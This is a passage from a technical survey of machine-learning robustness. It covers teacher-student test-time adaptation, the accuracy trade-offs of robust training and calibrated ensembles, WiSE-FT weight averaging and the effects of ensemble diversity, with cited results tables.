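teacherₙ = βⁿ × source + (1 − β) × Σ βⁿ⁻ⁱ × studentᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the student's versions so far. With β = 0.999, the source model's share falls to one half after about 700 updates and below 1% after 5,000. If the student has learned mistakes by then, so has the teacher, and the teacher's predictions pass them back to the student. The method of Marsden and colleagues avoids this by returning to the source weights at every step.

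As a remedy, Sójka and colleagues propose setting β to 1, so the teacher's weights never change. The student still adapts, and its predictions become the final ones. They first tested this with each of two training signals separately. "Consistency" trains the student to match the teacher's predictions, while "contrastive" trains the network to produce similar internal representations for different views of the same image. CCC is a long benchmark of corrupted images. The table gives the student's accuracy in per cent.

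| Training signal and teacher | ImageNet-C, once | ImageNet-C, 20 times | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Consistency, averaged teacher | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Consistency, fixed teacher | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive, averaged teacher | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Contrastive, fixed teacher | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

The two teachers perform about equally well on the standard sequence, and the collapse appears only in the longer runs. In tests of four complete methods on five long benchmarks with two batch sizes, the original versions fell at least a point below the source model in 21 of 40 cases, compared with three for the versions with fixed teachers.

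A fixed teacher can also limit useful adaptation. On the 20-fold ImageNet-C sequence with batches of 64, it lowered CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8%, the best result on that test, to 35.4%. In a longer run of 100 repetitions, a slowly changing teacher was ahead of the fixed one after 20 repetitions but later fell well below it. The better choice may therefore depend on how long the network will run before someone resets it.

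The team also counted negative flips, images that the source model classified correctly and the adapted one got wrong. The rate of these flips rose over time in most experiments with averaged teachers but stayed steady with fixed ones. This is consistent with errors accumulating, but the team counted flips on shifted images, so the rate doesn't measure forgetting on clean ones.

Zhao and colleagues tested CoTTA on CIFAR-10.1, which is closer to the original distribution. It scored 60.6%, compared with 87.2% for the source model. Resetting the model after each batch raised accuracy to 80.9%, so about three-quarters of the drop came from accumulated updates. These results may overstate how much accuracy CoTTA usually loses, because it also did unusually badly on CIFAR-10-C in the same benchmark. It scored 57.5%, whereas Marsden and colleagues measured 83.5% with a different network and settings.

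### Learning rates and source models

A small change in the settings can turn an accuracy gain into a large loss. Zhao and colleagues ran TENT on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, varying the learning rate and the number of gradient steps per batch. Accuracy ranged from 14.5% to 73.7%. At a learning rate of 0.005, one step per batch gave 73.3% and five steps gave 33.7%. SHOT's accuracy also varied widely, from 9.7% to 74.1%.

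Researchers normally choose such settings on labelled validation data, but a user who needs test-time adaptation has no labels from the new conditions. Even labels don't fully solve the problem. When Zhao and colleagues used the true labels to pick the best version of the network after every batch, accuracy rose for the first few batches and then dropped quickly. The best version for the current batch may have adapted too closely to it, and all later updates start from that version.

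EATA's Fisher penalty and CoTTA's random restoration of some source weights both reduced forgetting somewhat, but the results varied more with the learning rate and number of steps. A penalty against forgetting therefore gives users another setting to choose without labels.

Accuracy after adaptation also depends on the source model. Among versions of a ResNet-26 saved at different stages of training, those that were more accurate on corrupted images before adaptation were also more accurate after it. Zhao and colleagues then compared ways of altering the training images, including AugMix and PixMix, which blend images with distorted copies or other pictures. Both made the source model more robust, but adaptation then improved it only a little further.

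These training techniques, which the paper describes as potentially bad for test-time adaptation, reduce only the size of the gain from it. Among fully trained networks, AugMix and PixMix still gave the highest accuracy after adaptation. A robust source model makes fewer mistakes that adaptation needs to correct, so there is less reason to risk aggressive updates.

The final classifier also has to suit the class proportions in the test data. In an experiment with classifiers trained on imbalanced classes, TENT reduced the error from 12.6% to 7.0% when the test images had the same class proportions as the training images. When the proportions were different, the error was 96.5% before adaptation and 98.1% after. TENT makes existing decisions more confident, so it can't be expected to correct a classifier that favours the wrong classes.

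### Networks without batch normalisation

Many newer networks, including most vision transformers, use layer normalisation, which computes its mean and variance from one image at a time. Group normalisation does the same for groups of channels. With either method, the other images in a batch can affect a prediction only through the weight updates. This removes the main cause of TENT's accuracy losses on clean images, but not the risk of collapse.

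Niu and colleagues found that networks with group or layer normalisation adapt more stably than those with batch normalisation when batches are small, mix several shifts or have uneven class proportions. Entropy minimisation could still make them assign every image to one class, especially under severe shifts. As this happened, the gradients often grew suddenly and then shrank to almost nothing. Their method, SAR, skips images likely to produce large, noisy gradients and moves the weights towards values where small changes to them barely affect the entropy.

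Marsden and colleagues tested TENT on a standard vision transformer, ViT-B/16. It lowered the model's error on ImageNet-C from 60.2% to 54.5%, but raised it from 53.6% to 84.0% on a set of clip art, paintings and other pictures. Their own method, ROID, which includes weight averaging, lowered the error to 45.0% on both datasets.

The 2023 preprint of *Universal Test-time Adaptation* reports ImageNet-C accuracy for each corruption in a stream that mixed all 15. TENT raised the transformer's accuracy on low-contrast images from 18.2% to 33.3% but lowered it on frosted images from 54.8% to 51.2%. On brightened images, which are the closest to clean ones, accuracy hardly changed with TENT (70.8% to 71.4%) but was only 24.2% with CoTTA. A network without BN can therefore still lose much of its accuracy on nearly clean images if its weights drift far enough.

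Sójka and colleagues found the same risk in 2026, even though they used labels to choose the best learning rates. On long runs of CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA lowered the accuracy of a ResNet with group normalisation from 67.3% to 57.0%. Fixing the teacher prevented this loss, but accuracy only matched the source model's 67.3%. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C, all four original teacher-student methods improved on the source model, but by at most 3.0 points.

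### Vision-language models on clean test sets

*Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) tests CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat". The versions tested are vision transformers with layer normalisation. The table shows their accuracy, in per cent, on uncorrupted images while they adapt to those images.

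| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | 88.3 | 68.4 | 73.0 |
| TENT | 91.1 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| ETA (EATA without the Fisher penalty) | 91.4 | 73.0 | 73.6 |
| CLIPArTT | 89.1 | 70.2 | 72.1 |
| WATT-S | 89.8 | 72.3 | 74.5 |
| Mint | 91.6 | 74.1 | 75.6 |

Mint, the team's own method, updates the layer-normalisation weights so that images with different predicted classes move further apart in CLIP's internal representation. CLIPArTT and WATT-S also update CLIP's image encoder, using similarities among images and among texts. The only accuracy loss in the table is CLIPArTT's 0.9 points on ImageNet.

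The comparison probably favors most of the methods, because they averaged seven phrasings of each class description while the CLIP baseline appears to have used only one. On corrupted images, the extra phrasings without any adaptation added 2.4 points on CIFAR-10-C, 1.3 on CIFAR-100-C and 2.0 on ImageNet-C. If they add as much on clean ImageNet, TENT's apparent gain of 0.4 points becomes a loss of about 1.6, while Mint still gains 0.6. The same adjustment on CIFAR-100 would leave TENT with a gain of 2.5 points. Testing the baseline with all seven phrasings on clean images would show whether these estimates are right.

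Clean images also aren't necessarily in-distribution for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images, not on the CIFAR-10 or ImageNet training sets. CIFAR's tiny pictures probably look quite different from most of CLIP's training images, which may be why TENT helped much more on CIFAR than on ImageNet. A gain on clean CIFAR-10 may therefore come from adapting to a real shift, so it is weak evidence for what would happen with a network trained on CIFAR-10.

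These tests measure accuracy during adaptation, not forgetting. Mint restores its original weights after every batch, so they don't drift, but it keeps running averages of past image representations and gradients. If a stream changed from foggy to clear pictures, those averages would still partly reflect the foggy ones. Mint's gain over CLIP did shrink when Bao and colleagues mixed all 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, to 6.9 points from 12.0 when it adapted to each corruption separately.

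## Why do robustly trained models lose in-distribution accuracy, and can ensembling recover it?

Robust training often lowers in-distribution (ID) accuracy because it stops a network from using features that help on ordinary data but fail elsewhere. Averaging the robust network's predictions with those of a standard network usually recovers the loss. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022), Kumar, Ma and colleagues tested this on 11 natural distribution shifts. The standard models averaged 88.7% on ID data and 65.2% on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, while the robust models averaged 86.8% and 72.3%. Ensembles of one standard and one robust model scored 90.3% and 74.5%.

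These ensembles take twice as much computation as a single model. Averaging the two models' weights avoids the extra computation, but its effect on ID accuracy varies more.

### The spurious-feature argument

The usual explanation for the loss has four premises:

1. Some features predict the label in the training distribution but not in others.
2. Within the training distribution, these features add information that the other features don't provide.
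3. A standard model learns to use this information well.
4. Robust training stops the model from using it, without making the model better at using the rest.

If all four are true, the robust model will make more mistakes on ID data. Suppose an animal's shape identifies it correctly 80% of the time, and the background does so 90% of the time in the training distribution. On ID data, a model that follows the background whenever the two disagree scores 90%, and one that ignores the background scores 80%. If there are two equally common animals and the background becomes random, the first model's accuracy falls to 50% while the second's stays at 80%.

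In LandCover, a realistic dataset that Kumar and colleagues used, the task is to identify land types, such as grassland or savanna, from a series of satellite measurements. The standard model also receives climate data for each location, but the robust model doesn't. The training data come from outside Africa, where the standard model scored 76.9% and the robust model 72.7%. In Africa, the standard model scored 55.7% and the robust model 60.4%. By the break-even formula from the first section, replacing the standard model with the robust one raises overall accuracy only if at least 47% of the data come from Africa. The robust model also had an extra round of pre-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the climate data.

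*StarFT* (2025) offers more direct evidence. It fine-tunes the image-text model CLIP with a penalty for relying on spurious features. Strengthening the penalty raised OOD accuracy and lowered ID accuracy, as we would expect from the argument. But a strong penalty could also lower ID accuracy by making the training data harder to fit.

### When the argument fails

Discarding a feature doesn't lower accuracy if other features provide the same information. This may be why the robust model lost just 0.2 points on Cropland, where the task is to recognise farmland in satellite images, and gained 0.1 on Living-17, a set of animal photographs.

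A standard model can also use a feature badly, for example by overfitting to it. In Kumar and colleagues' CelebA test, the models classified portraits as showing a man or a woman. The standard model also received seven tags, such as whether the person had a beard, yet its ID accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 94.5% for the robust model. Extra inputs would never lower an ideal learner's ID accuracy, because it could ignore unhelpful ones. Either the standard model used the tags badly, or the robust model benefited from its extra pre-training.

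The robust model also had higher ID accuracy in two other tests. On DomainNet sketches, it scored 89.2% and the standard model scored 83.9%, possibly because fine-tuning all of the standard model's pretrained weights overwrote useful features. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with artificial backgrounds, the robust model scored 93.2% and the standard model scored 88.3%.

Robust models can lose accuracy for reasons that have little to do with spurious features. On ImageNet, the robust model was CLIP without fine-tuning, which scored 68.4%, compared with 81.7% for a fine-tuned version. Much of this gap probably exists because CLIP had never trained on ImageNet's labels. On CIFAR-10, the robust model learned only a new last layer and scored 92.0%, compared with 97.4% for a model with all layers fine-tuned. The average in-distribution loss of 1.9 points therefore combines losses with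 different causes.

### Calibrating the models before averaging

Kumar and colleagues' method combines a standard and a robust model already trained for the same task. It first adjusts each model's confidence by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a number T. The team chose T separately for each model so that the model's average confidence on 500 held-out ID examples matched its accuracy. The method then averages the two models' probabilities. It uses no OOD data.

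Calibration matters because, when an ensemble averages probabilities, an overconfident prediction can override a more accurate one. For example, if the standard model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to class A and 0.4 to class B, and the robust model assigns 0.2 and 0.8, the average for A is 0.4, so the ensemble predicts B.

Now suppose training has inflated the standard model's outputs fivefold. With two classes, a probability p corresponds to a logit of

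ln[p / (1 − p)],

which is 0.405 for p = 0.6. Multiplying this by five gives 2.03, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. The average for A rises to 0.54, so the ensemble now predicts A. The standard model has learned nothing new, and its own answer was A all along. Dividing its outputs by T = 5 restores the original probability and the ensemble's original answer.

Inflation like this is common because a network that already fits its training data can lower its training loss further by making its outputs larger. The ensemble would still combine the standard and robust models well if both were inflated by the same factor, but they are trained differently, so one is usually more overconfident than the other.

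### Why adding the evidence is optimal

The theory behind the method assumes that the two models' outputs are conditionally independent given the label. Among pictures of cats, for example, knowing that the standard model is unsure would reveal nothing about how sure the robust model is. Let s and r be the outputs of the standard and robust models. Bayes' rule then gives

P(y | s, r) ∝ P(y | s) × P(y | r) / P(y).

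If all classes are equally common, P(y) doesn't affect the ranking. If both models are also calibrated, their predicted probabilities equal P(y | s) and P(y | r), so multiplying them, which is equivalent to adding the models' logits, ranks the classes correctly. This implies Kumar and colleagues' proposition that no other way of combining the two outputs makes fewer mistakes on ID data. Using either model alone counts as one way of combining them, so the ensemble is at least as accurate as each model on ID data.

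In the example, the calibrated odds in favour of A are (0.6/0.4) × (0.2/0.8) = 0.375. This corresponds to a probability of 27%, so B is the better answer.

These assumptions are strong. The two models' outputs are unlikely to be fully independent, since a blurred photograph, for example, is hard for both, and multiplying their probabilities counts any shared evidence twice. The proposition also requires every predicted probability to be correct, while temperature scaling only matches the average confidence to the accuracy. When some classes are more common than others, the formula needs a correction for P(y).

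The practical method averages the two models' probabilities, although the theory is based on multiplying them. With two classes, both rules always pick the same class, because each picks class A exactly when the two models' probabilities for A add up to more than 1. With more classes, the rules can differ. Averaging was more accurate than multiplying by 1.7 points on DomainNet and by 4.2 points on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic versions of ImageNet classes. On the other OOD tests, the two rules were within half a point of each other.

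For shifted data, Kumar and colleagues prove that the ensemble is at least as accurate as either model in two situations. In one, the spurious features are missing. For example, a model trained on black bears and sloth bears might rely on a sloth bear's shaggy mane, which polar bears don't have. If the standard model's output then favors no class, the ensemble's prediction matches the robust model's. In the other, the evidence in both models' outputs weakens by the same factor. Both models become overconfident, but their relative influence on the ensemble is still right.

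Real shifts don't always fit either description. On the African LandCover data, the standard model was more confident than the robust model (72.0% vs. 66.0% on average) but less accurate (55.7% vs. 60.4%), even after calibration on ID data. The ensemble still reached 60.8% accuracy, slightly better than both, so the theory doesn't fully explain why the method works.

### Results on natural shifts

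The table shows accuracy in per cent for eight of the 11 natural shifts. In iWildCam, the models identify animals photographed by automatic cameras, and the OOD images come from cameras in new locations. In Entity-30, the models sort images into broad categories, such as food, and the OOD images show types within those categories that were absent from training.

| Dataset (shifted test set) | ID: standard | ID: robust | ID: ensemble | OOD: standard | OOD: robust | OOD: ensemble |
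|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LandCover | 76.9 | 72.7 | 77.2 | 55.7 | 60.4 | 60.8 |
| Cropland | 95.3 | 95.1 | 95.6 | 85.6 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| iWildCam | 82.4 | 81.8 | 84.0 | 61.1 | 63.0 | 66.3 |
| Entity-30 | 93.6 | 90.7 | 93.7 | 60.7 | 63.2 | 64.7 |
| Living-17 | 96.9 | 97.0 | 97.2 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| CelebA (people in hats) | 90.4 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 74.5 | 76.3 | 77.6 |
| ImageNet (ImageNet-R) | 81.7 | 68.4 | 82.0 | 52.4 | 77.5 | 77.9 |
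| ImageNet (ImageNet-V2) | 81.7 | 68.4 | 82.0 | 71.5 | 61.9 | 73.2 |

The ensemble matched or beat the better of its two members on eight of the nine in-distribution test sets and on 10 of the 11 shifted ones. In the two exceptions, it closed more than 95% of the gap between its members.

About four-fifths of the ensemble's average ID gain of 1.6 points over the standard models comes from DomainNet and CelebA, where the robust model was already more accurate on ID data. On the six ID test sets where the robust model was less accurate, it trailed the standard model by an average of 4.4 points. On average, the ensemble recovered all of that loss but finished only 0.4 points above the standard model.

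Kumar and colleagues also compared their ensemble with self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions on unlabelled data. The ensemble had higher ID accuracy on all three datasets in this comparison. Its OOD accuracy was 0.7 points higher on Cropland, but 0.2 points lower on LandCover and 1.1 points lower on CelebA. Self-training produces a single model, which takes less compute to run, but it needs a lot of unlabelled data.

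### What calibration contributes

Across these 11 shifts and three synthetic ones, averaging the models without calibration gave 89.4% accuracy on ID data and 73.1% on OOD data. Calibration raised these to 90.0% and 74.7%.

Much of calibration's benefit on natural shifts came from DomainNet, where it raised OOD accuracy from 78.7% to 86.1%. The standard model was badly overconfident on DomainNet's shifted images, with an expected calibration error of 0.295, compared with 0.018 for the robust model. On the other ten natural shifts, calibration added about half a percentage point on average. Calibration seems to help mainly when a reasonably calibrated model is paired with a very overconfident one.

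An alternative is to choose each model's weight in the average by testing different values on ID data. This gave similar ID accuracy but only 72.1% on OOD data. On ImageNet, the tuned weights raised ID accuracy by 0.3 points over the calibrated ensemble but lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R from 77.9% to 64.0%. The standard model's shortcuts improve its accuracy on ID data, so tuning on that data tends to give the standard model too much weight.

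*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports that the best strategy for keeping ensembles well calibrated under shift was to calibrate the members before averaging, without using OOD data. It also reports that improving calibration under shift often worsens it on ID data. These results are about calibration, so they don't directly confirm the accuracy gains.

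### Compared with two standard models

A fairer comparison for a two-model ensemble is another two-model ensemble. Kumar and colleagues made this comparison on six datasets, with all models calibrated.

| Ensemble | Average ID accuracy (%) | Average OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard models | 90.7 | 68.8 |
| Two robust models | 89.7 | 76.2 |
| One of each | 91.8 | 76.5 |

The mixed ensemble had the best averages, but its ID advantage again comes from DomainNet and CelebA. On Entity-30, CIFAR-10 and LandCover, where the robust model was clearly less accurate on ID data, two standard models beat the mixed pair by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 points. Replacing one standard member with a robust one therefore loses some of the ID accuracy gained by ensembling standard models on these datasets.

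The mixed pair is usually still the better choice. On the same three datasets, it was 3.0 to 3.8 points more accurate under shift. By the break-even formula, it has the higher overall accuracy once about 13% of the data are shifted. Someone who expects almost no shift would do slightly better with two standard models.

### When spurious features point the wrong way

The ensemble helps less when a shift makes a spurious feature predict the wrong label. In Waterbirds, for example, most training pictures show waterbirds in front of water and landbirds in front of land, but the shifted pictures swap the backgrounds.

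Suppose a shifted picture shows a landbird in front of a lake. The robust model relies mainly on the bird and gives "landbird" a probability of 0.7. The standard model relies mainly on the lake and gives "landbird" a probability of 0.1. The average is 0.4, so the ensemble wrongly predicts "waterbird". That prediction would have been sensible in the training distribution, where a lake is strong evidence of a waterbird. Calibrating on ID data can't correct the mistake, because those data don't show that the relation will reverse.

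Kumar and colleagues prove that if the standard model's evidence reverses in this way, the ensemble's accuracy lies between those of its members. They tested this on three synthetic shifts. In MNLI, the task is to determine whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" signal a contradiction only in the ID data. In CivilComments, the task is to identify toxic comments, and mentions of Christianity are associated with non-toxic ones. The OOD columns show accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as landbirds in front of water.

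| Dataset | ID: standard | ID: robust | ID: ensemble | OOD: standard | OOD: robust | OOD: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3 | 93.2 | 92.9 | 60.4 | 88.1 | 81.1 |
| MNLI | 82.9 | 81.5 | 82.8 | 65.5 | 77.4 | 73.2 |
| CivilComments | 92.8 | 86.3 | 91.4 | 56.8 | 84.2 | 71.8 |

The ensemble's worst-group accuracy was 4 to 12 points lower than the robust model's. On CivilComments, its ID accuracy was also 1.4 points lower than the standard model's, so it didn't fully recover the ID loss. Calibration lowered OOD accuracy on CivilComments from 76.0% to 71.8% but raised it on Waterbirds from 66.9% to 81.1%.

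Anyone who suspects that a shortcut could reverse in use should therefore test the ensemble on the groups most at risk. If errors on one group matter more than the average error, the robust model alone may be the better choice. The ensemble could also do worse than the robust model if class proportions change a lot, because the proofs for shifted data assume that they stay the same.

### Averaging weights instead of predictions

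Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed a version that needs only one network at prediction time. Their method, WiSE-FT, starts with a pretrained model such as CLIP that can already classify images without fine-tuning. It fine-tunes a copy in the usual way and then averages the two sets of weights:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

Here θ₀ is the original set of weights, θ₁ is the fine-tuned set and α is the mixing weight. Setting α to 1 gives the fine-tuned model. Wortsman and colleagues recommend an α of 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. Test-time adaptation methods sometimes average their weights with the source model's in a similar way after every batch, but WiSE-FT does it once, after training.

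The table shows accuracy in per cent for a large CLIP model, with α = 0.5 for the averages. The shifted column gives the mean over five test sets, including ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R.

| Model | ImageNet | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| Last layer fine-tuned, then averaged | 83.7 | 75.9 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
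| All layers fine-tuned, then averaged | 86.8 | 76.9 |

Averaging the weights after fine-tuning all the layers raised accuracy on both in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution data. It also raised ID accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 points on seven datasets, including ImageNet and CIFAR-10. When only the last layer was fine-tuned, averaging lowered ID accuracy by 1.5 points. Averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the raw outputs, because the last layer's output is proportional to its weights.

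In networks with more than one layer, averaging the weights can give very different results from averaging the outputs. For example, a network that multiplies its input x by a and then by b outputs x both when a = b = 1 and when a = b = −1. Averaging the outputs of these two networks gives x, but averaging their weights gives a = b = 0, a network that outputs zero for every input.

Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points typically leaves accuracy no better than guessing, so WiSE-FT can't merge the members of an ordinary deep ensemble. Fine-tuned weights usually stay in the same low-loss region as the original ones, but they can leave it. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) suggests that this may happen with its own training method, which would make averaging with the original model less useful.

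Wortsman and colleagues studied last-layer fine-tuning, where the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models can be separated. They found that the two models make different mistakes, and that the original is usually more confident under shift while the fine-tuned model is more confident on ImageNet. When the models are combined, the better one for each kind of image therefore tends to have more influence. Kumar and colleagues' LandCover result is an exception to this pattern.

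They also found that averaging predictions could reduce the trade-off without calibration. This agrees with Kumar and colleagues' results, in which calibration had little effect on most natural shifts. Outside classification, *Discovering Physical Directions in Weight Space* (2026) uses networks to simulate physical systems and found almost no difference between averaging weights, which had an error of 0.165, and averaging outputs, which had an error of 0.164. Averaging outputs took twice as much computation.

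Kumar and colleagues object that choosing α well may require OOD data, and choosing an ensemble's weights by ID accuracy worked poorly in their tests. Fixing α at 0.5 avoids having to choose it from data, but 0.5 isn't always best. For a vision transformer pretrained on 300 million labelled images, Wortsman and colleagues used α = 0.8, which raised OOD accuracy by 2.2 points and kept ImageNet accuracy within 0.2 points of the fine-tuned model's.

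### Tests on current pretrained models

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly tests weight averaging, with mixed results. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports one of the better results, from a large image-text model fine-tuned to recognise the birds in the CUB-200 dataset. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights equally (α = 0.5) gave 91.5% accuracy on these birds, compared with 91.1% for the fine-tuned model, and raised accuracy on a separate set of birds from 71.6% to 82.3%. Fine-tuning had evidently not destroyed the model's broader knowledge, since averaging in the original weights recovered much of it.

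On a small CLIP model, weight averaging recovered much less. The table shows accuracy in per cent after fine-tuning on ImageNet, from *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026). TPGM is another robust fine-tuning method, PMG-AFT trains on adversarially altered images, and GRACE is the paper's own method.

| Method | ImageNet | Shifted images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 63.35 | 57.44 | 8.82 |
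| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.86 | 56.59 | 8.95 |
| WiSE-FT | 70.20 | 58.05 | 9.04 |
| TPGM | 74.13 | 57.56 | 8.89 |
| PMG-AFT | 58.20 | 43.40 | 19.57 |
| GRACE | 74.21 | 57.01 | 22.44 |

WiSE-FT lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 4.7 points and raised it on shifted images by only 1.5, so it improves overall accuracy only if at least 76% of the images are shifted. A larger α would presumably recover some of the ID accuracy. Averaging had little OOD accuracy to restore because fine-tuning had lowered it by less than a point in this model, compared with almost five points in the large CLIP model that Wortsman and colleagues used.

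The benefit of weight averaging also depends on how well the original model does the task. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) found that WiSE-FT with α = 0.5 improved every baseline on DomainNet, where CLIP is already strong. On iWildCam, where CLIP is weak (8.7% ID accuracy without fine-tuning, according to *StarFT*), the baselines did better without WiSE-FT. The iWildCam finding conflicts with that of Wortsman and colleagues, who reported a gain of 6.2 points on shifted iWildCam data even though the original model scored under 30%. Differences in the models or the fine-tuning may explain the conflict, but neither paper settles it.

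A speech-recognition test fits the newer result. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) fine-tuned a speech model for a language with little training data, then averaged its weights with the original ones at α values from 0.3 to 0.7. The word error rate rose steadily as the weights moved towards the original model, and the fine-tuned model did best without any averaging. Averaging in the original weights adds little when the original model can barely do the task.

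Weight averaging helps less with some newer training methods. *StarFT* reports that averaging didn't raise its ID accuracy, even when α was chosen to raise it, perhaps because its training already draws on the original model's predictions. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports small gains from averaging with its method, from 82.5% to 82.6% in ID accuracy and from 63.2% to 63.5% in OOD accuracy.

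However, a training penalty isn't necessarily better than averaging. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) trained models to find videos by the timing of events, with a penalty that preserved their general search ability. Averaging the weights of a model trained without the penalty gave about the same result, though the penalty removed the need to choose α.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) also applied WiSE-FT to small language models after fine-tuning them on reasoning problems. Averaging the weights made the models more likely to solve a competition mathematics problem at least once in several attempts. That success rate depends on the variety of a model's answers as well as its accuracy, so it doesn't show whether averaging recovers ID accuracy lost to robust training.

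There is less recent evidence on averaging predictions. *COOkeD* (2025) combines an ordinary image classifier with CLIP. The two models can have completely different architectures, which weight averaging doesn't allow. But the method is designed to detect images from unfamiliar classes, not to classify shifted images.

It's unclear whether either remedy can recover the much larger losses from adversarial training. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, four adversarial fine-tuning methods scored between 47.4% and 58.2% on ImageNet, below even CLIP without fine-tuning. GRACE avoided such a large loss, although this result comes from the paper's own comparison. Kumar and colleagues didn't test adversarially trained models. Calibration would probably matter when ensembling one with a standard model, since *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that adversarial training worsens calibration across a broad range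 of image classifiers. Averaging might recover the ID accuracy, but it could also weaken the protection against attacks. An attack that makes the standard model confidently wrong would pull the ensemble towards the wrong answer, much as the swapped backgrounds do in Waterbirds.

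## Does making ensemble members more diverse lower accuracy?

Training ensemble members to disagree usually lowers in-distribution accuracy when the members are large, accurate networks. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) found that training with a strong diversity term cut the ImageNet accuracy of three averaged ResNet-18s from 71.49% to 70.16%. The same kind of training often makes ensembles of small networks more accurate. Diversifying only the final classifiers while keeping the features fixed may reduce accuracy less, though nobody seems to have compared the two approaches directly.

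### Why members should differ

An ensemble can correct a mistake only if some of its members don't make it. Suppose three classifiers are each right 80% of the time and the ensemble takes a majority vote. If they always make the same mistakes, the ensemble is also right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of them are right

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

of the time.

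Diversity could matter more when a shortcut fails. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling cows from camels. A network may learn that cows stand on grass and camels on sand. If all three members of an ensemble rely on the background and the backgrounds become random, the ensemble's accuracy falls to 50%. If one member relies on the background, one on the hump and one on the coat, only the first member's accuracy falls to 50%. If their mistakes are independent, the majority vote is still right 80% of the time.

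Older ensemble methods use weaker members to get more diversity. A random forest trains each decision tree on a random sample of the examples and features, which makes the individual trees less accurate but their average more accurate. The members of a plain deep ensemble differ only in their random seeds, so many researchers have tried to make them more diverse.

### The training objective

The usual approach trains all the members together and subtracts a weighted diversity term:

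training loss = average member loss − β × diversity.

A natural measure of diversity is the average member loss minus the loss of the ensemble. For the Brier score, this is the variance among the members' predictions. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, point out that the objective then becomes

(1 − β) × average member loss + β × ensemble loss.

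Setting β to 0 gives ordinary independent training, while setting it to 1 gives joint training, which minimises the ensemble's loss as if the members were parts of one large network. As β rises, a member's mistake adds less to the training loss if the other members compensate for it.

### Why confident networks have little to gain

Suppose four ensemble members classify an image into one of two classes, and each gives the true class a probability of 0.98. These probabilities can't rise much, so nearly all disagreement has to come from lowering some of them. If one member's probability falls to 0.80, its Brier score rises from 2 × 0.02² = 0.0008 to 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. The ensemble's average probability falls to 0.935. It still picks the right class, but its Brier score rises from 0.0008 to 0.0085, which is about ten times worse.

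This change increases the training loss at every β up to 1, but the increase shrinks from 0.0198 when β is 0 to 0.0077 when β is 1. The loss therefore penalizes members less than half as much for becoming less confident on images that the ensemble already classifies well.

Disagreement can help when the members are unsure. For example, if all four members give the true class a probability of 0.45, the ensemble is wrong, but raising one member's probability to 0.85 brings the average to 0.55 and makes the ensemble right.

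Diversity training can't identify in advance which predictions would be wrong, so it also affects ones that would be correct. Abe and colleagues looked at the CIFAR-10 test images on which diversity training produced the most disagreement. An ordinary ensemble already classified most of them correctly. This was true for both small and large networks, but large networks make more confident and correct predictions, so there are more correct predictions for diversity training to disrupt.

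Two other results support this explanation. Large networks that predict a number instead of a class can benefit from diversity training, since one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Diversity training harmed classifiers less when they were trained with label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence.

### Large and small networks

The main experiments covered 574 ensembles on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Each ensemble had four members with the same architecture, or three on ImageNet. The large architectures included ResNet-18, VGG-11 and DenseNet-121, and the small ones were ResNet-8 and LeNet. The team tried four measures of diversity and varied the weight on diversity so that some runs pushed the members apart and others pulled them together.

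Encouraging diversity improved 73% of 86 small-network ensembles. Among 134 large-network ensembles, it made 61% worse, had no statistically significant effect on 29%, and improved about 10%. Some of the large ensembles became less accurate than a single network.

Discouraging diversity had nearly the opposite effect. It harmed 56% of 82 small-network ensembles, but 74% of 149 large-network ensembles did at least as well as without it. The team suggests that making members more similar may reduce random variation in their predictions, much as using a larger network does, but did not test this. All these percentages depend on which weights the team tried, since a strong weight can do more harm than a weak one.

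The ImageNet results show how the loss grows with the weight. This table gives the accuracy of three averaged ResNet-18s. (The paper uses γ = −β, and one of its formulas has the sign reversed.)

| Diversity weight β | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| −0.1 (discouraged) | 71.37 |
| 0 (ordinary training) | 71.49 |
| 0.5 | 71.10 |
| 0.9 | 70.16 |

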